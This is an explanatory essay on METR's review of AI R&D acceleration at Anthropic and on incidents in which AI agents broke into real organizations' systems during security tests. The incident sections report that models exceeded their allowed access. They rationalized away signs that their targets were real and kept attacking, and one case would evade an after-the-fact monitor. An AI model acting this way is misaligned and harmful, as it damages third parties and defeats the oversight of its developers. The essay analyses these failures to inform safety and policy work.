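METR published two reviews on November 5. The broader one is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing around 15 employees and examining the company's internal test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

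They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a company index, based on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, that combines many test scores into one measure of ability. The estimate depends considerably on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
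|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate is also little guide to messy work without clear answers. There is good evidence of some acceleration, but the public figures can't show whether it is above or below 2.

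It's also uncertain how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. On a strict reading, that could fall short of the threshold, but Anthropic only requires that the doubling be plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that the threshold has already been crossed.

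The result surprised close observers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also explains that outsiders could miss the acceleration because scores for public models alone can look like one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when analysts add the company's unreleased models. Self-assessment is hard to replace because outsiders can't see the strongest evidence unless the company shares it.

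METR saw much of that evidence, but the public can't see most of the strongest parts, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted them. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed. These terms were better than those for a smaller METR review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, though it did not ask for any cuts.

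Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let elected officials see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

The other publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), directly addresses the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning. Faster research does no harm by itself, but it gives people less time to notice and fix problems in each new model. An early warning is useful only if it comes while the danger is still low, so the low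 risk did not justify a delay in declaring that the threshold had been crossed.

### Meeting the threshold on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, so it also had to describe these risks to investors. On November 2 it amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026), adds that the company had not found any current model that crossed it. Anthropic also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

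On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again to say it had now determined that the company had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that these statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

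The declaration is evidence that lower stakes make it easier to admit that a threshold has been crossed. In February, when an admission could have triggered burdensome duties, Anthropic found that its model was below the threshold. In November it declared the threshold met even though the measurements were ambiguous. But METR had just published its findings, and the company's research had sped up since February, so the change in the rules may not have caused the declaration.

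The prospectus also gave Anthropic an incentive to exaggerate. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its competitors if this fails. Investors who believed in that plan would have welcomed news of faster progress. But a company can be sued for misleading investors, and METR's estimate supports the statement.

Version 3.0 attached few new duties to the threshold. Anthropic had to carry out its own list of measures, but it had already launched the security research by April. It had to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model, and METR had just completed such a review. It had to delay development only if it had a clear lead or all its competitors with comparable models were well protected. In April it had also added a reminder that it could still pause whenever it thought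 this appropriate.

The 2023 promise might have required much more. In 2025 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and crossing it required safeguards stricter than ASL-3. If a model had crossed it before those safeguards were ready, the company would have had to stop or use its escape clause. Anthropic could have argued that the old threshold applied to individual models and that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. But the dispute would at least have been about whether to stop, whereas under version 3.0 a declaration led mainly to more reporting.

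Anthropic then took two steps that version 3.0 did not require. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. At twice the old pace, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay once did, which is a real sacrifice unless the company's other research makes up for it. Nobody outside Anthropic can make it wait the full six weeks, and it can shorten the 14-day wait at any time.

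## AI systems break into outside computers during tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, but the break-ins could have caused serious harm. Such near misses are warnings, but people often take them as proof that they were safe. Staff at OpenAI did not act on the first warnings. After one of the victims went public, officials in Brussels and Washington responded within weeks.

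### How the incidents came to light

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported a breach on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 security tests in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases within a day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had told Claude each time that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left a connection open. One Claude model obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data, and another's actions affected 15 outside systems. Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

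In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, while collecting records for METR. It then scanned 481 million records and found no others as serious. Meta reported that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

In its first search, Anthropic found break-ins in six test runs, about one in every 23,500. Companies run these tests many thousands of times, so even a rate this low can lead to break-ins.

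### Anthropic changes its verdict

In July Anthropic judged its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that its targets were part of the exercise. On September 9 Anthropic withdrew that judgment. It now thought the models had shown biased reasoning by explaining away signs that their surroundings were real, and recklessness by continuing the task when this could do harm.

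The change came mostly from experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the record were much more likely to conclude that the targets were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

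In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written after the July disclosure, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats the incidents as containment failures that ordinary security practice can prevent. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its own cases. But containment isn't the whole problem, because Mythos 5 often didn't stop once it had good reason to think that its target was real. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because before doing any harm, the newer models correctly said that they were in a simulation.

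### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who skipped a peer review and the investigation of a possible design flaw because time was short. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the endings differed. In the first, the spacecraft worked. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, and the mission survived only because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the same problem destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

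In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a probable dust storm or wait. Everyone received the same estimate of the danger. Of those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, 75% chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in July. One of its models had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and Anthropic cited this as a reason for "cautious optimism". When researchers later restarted the model from the same point in the record, it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now says the model may have stopped by luck.

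When nobody knows how dangerous break-ins are, a harmless one is some evidence that the danger is lower. Suppose an official expects one break-in a year and gives each a 10% chance of doing serious harm, which means 0.1 serious incidents a year. The official is about as confident of that 10% as someone who has seen ten break-ins, one of them harmful. Then eight break-ins happen in one year, all harmless. The official is now in the position of someone who has seen 18 break-ins, one of them harmful, so the estimated chance of serious harm from each falls to 1 in 18, or 5.6%. But if eight a year becomes normal, the official should expect 8 × 1/18, or about 0.44, serious incidents a year, more than four times the original estimate. In reality, part of any such increase in break-ins would come from searching harder, since nobody had looked for most of these cases before July.

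How people describe an escape also matters. In later experiments on hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions after a danger had passed them by, unless they could see how close it had come. After two attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) believed that the attackers had reached nothing sensitive, but it still called the attacks near misses and spent more on security.

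### Booster damage at NASA and alerts at OpenAI

An organization can also get used to warnings gradually. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how this happened at NASA. The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets had expected no hot gas to reach the rubber rings that sealed the joints. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. They ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. The day before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in unusually cold weather, but they could not prove the danger and their managers overruled them. A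 joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She argued that managers mostly followed the rules, and that each decision looked reasonable beside the one before. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. An organization in this position has to compare the current system with the original design from time to time, because hiring more honest people isn't enough to protect it.

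Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's technical report. In May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

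Anthropic's history is closer to Vaughan's account. The company had described milder forms of both faults in the safety documents for earlier models, one of which fixed prices in a business test after producing reasons to justify it. It then called the summer's incidents more severe but not "a new kind of misalignment". NASA's engineers similarly saw their seals as a known problem that had got somewhat worse. Unlike the engineers, Anthropic published its doubts and said the incidents had changed its view of how much harm such faults could do.

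The staff who dismissed alerts have a defense, which is that false alarms far outnumber real ones when dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If six runs in 141,006 are dangerous, it will raise about 1,400 false alarms and six real ones, so staff will look at nearly 240 alerts for each real one. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy makes the related point in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a warning sign is of little practical use if it turns up across millions of records. The volume of false alarms excuses missing a single alert, but it is a weaker excuse at OpenAI, where people had seen agents reaching the internet a month before the alert.

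### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes the company made in August. It paused security tests of unreleased models by outside testers, briefly paused its own, and added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions as they happen and alerts a person. Outside testers must now isolate their test systems, check the isolation before each test, and tell the model what it may not touch. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training, part of which was still paused at the end of the month. OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model.

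The companies made these substantial changes before any regulator ordered them to, but the effect of the changes is less certain. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in the incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it, too, to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic has given METR broad access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

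### The European Commission's questions

On July 31 Reuters reported that the European Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security (including whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organization in the EU.

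Formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

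The companies may have a good legal defense. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties, which apply to models already on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI blamed the attack mainly on an internal research model it had never released. But Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would be easier to argue about a model the company went on to sell, such as Claude Opus 4.7, than about one it never released.

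The exemption sensibly lets researchers study a dangerous ability without first meeting all the rules for a commercial product. But companies test their most capable models before release, often with the usual safeguards switched off. An exemption for harmless laboratory work makes little sense once a test has damaged someone else's computers. The Commission could say so in guidance even if it loses the argument about these two companies.

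American state law has a similar gap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows that New York and Illinois define a reportable incident exactly as California's SB 53 does, so their laws might not have required a report of the OpenAI attack either. The exception for models that deceive their developer would probably not cover Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic found that Claude had hidden nothing. Even a required report has to contain little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behavior or security failures. Under their rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report what its staff saw in May.

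### Absorbed inside, acted on outside

In 2026, people inside OpenAI treated the early warnings as routine. Politicians responded quickly by the standards of government. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced two bills, one of which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. By November, California's governor was citing such incidents to argue for stricter rules. But four months after the attack, no legislature had passed a new reporting rule for incidents of this kind, and no regulator had penalized anyone.

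The events in May already showed that agents could get out of a test environment, but only OpenAI knew about them. The main change between June and July was that outsiders found out. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, as two of Anthropic's victims did, outsiders might not have learned about the rest until much later.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Fortune (2026) that the attack might not have led to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed American policymakers. It is less clear that the attack should have changed the minds of people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. The sceptics in the 2023 project had named stronger evidence that might change their minds, namely models that could survive on their own outside the laboratory. Anthropic's cases fall well short of that.

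### Preparing for the harm last seen

A vivid incident can also attract too much attention. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues give two examples in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). The US government planned its emergency response around 15 disaster scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed its list of what the country needed. In Britain, pandemic influenza topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as often happened with COVID-19.

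Some of the response to the break-ins has this weakness. Anthropic added a pre-release test that closely copies the conditions of its own incidents, and admits that other gaps probably remain. A shutdown law helps when somebody notices a runaway agent, but not when a person uses a model to design a weapon. If every safety team spends the next year securing its test environments, other dangers may get less attention than they did before July.

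Mengesha and colleagues apply robust decision-making to this problem. In a small pilot, they rated 13 of 65 possible government abilities against very different scenarios. Mobilizing institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. They treat this ranking as tentative because at most two people rated each ability. Still, it suggests that after a near miss, officials can ask which general weakness it exposed, such as slow reporting, as well as how to prevent a repeat.

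### What aviation does with near misses

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. The US government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs rather than the agency that punishes violations. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in confidential reports of near misses. Staff remove names, look for patterns and send warnings to the whole industry. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

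AI companies were in United's position in the spring of 2026. OpenAI knew in May that its agents were getting out, but Anthropic had not yet discovered its own cases from January and April. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's public statement in July. If OpenAI had shared a warning in May, Anthropic might have started two months sooner.

| | Aviation in the United States | AI at the end of 2026 |
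|---|---|---|
| Near misses without harm | A neutral body collects them | Companies mostly choose whether to disclose them |
| Protection for people who report | Confidentiality, and usually no penalty for honest mistakes | Whistleblower laws that cover some employees |
| Warnings to competitors | Routine | Left to company statements, with an alert scheme promised in the Paris Call |
| Accidents during tests | Independent investigators can examine them | Investigators need the company's consent or a legal order |

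People who report failures need protection partly because stricter rules, if badly designed, could discourage voluntary reports, as the scholar Laseter warns in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). OpenAI's experience supports the warning. It published a detailed account of its failures, and it now faces a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and demands from other states to preserve its documents. Aviation deals with this problem by having one body learn from mistakes and another punish them, while still fully investigating serious accidents.

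AI companies could not copy aviation's reporting system exactly. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, so leaving names out of a report protects the person who sent it. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and competitors could often guess which one had the accident. Some reports would also describe security flaws that attackers could use. A neutral body could privately send the technical lesson to every developer, then publish the details after the flaw was fixed. It would also have to accept reports from employees, since a company will not think to report a warning it has decided is routine.
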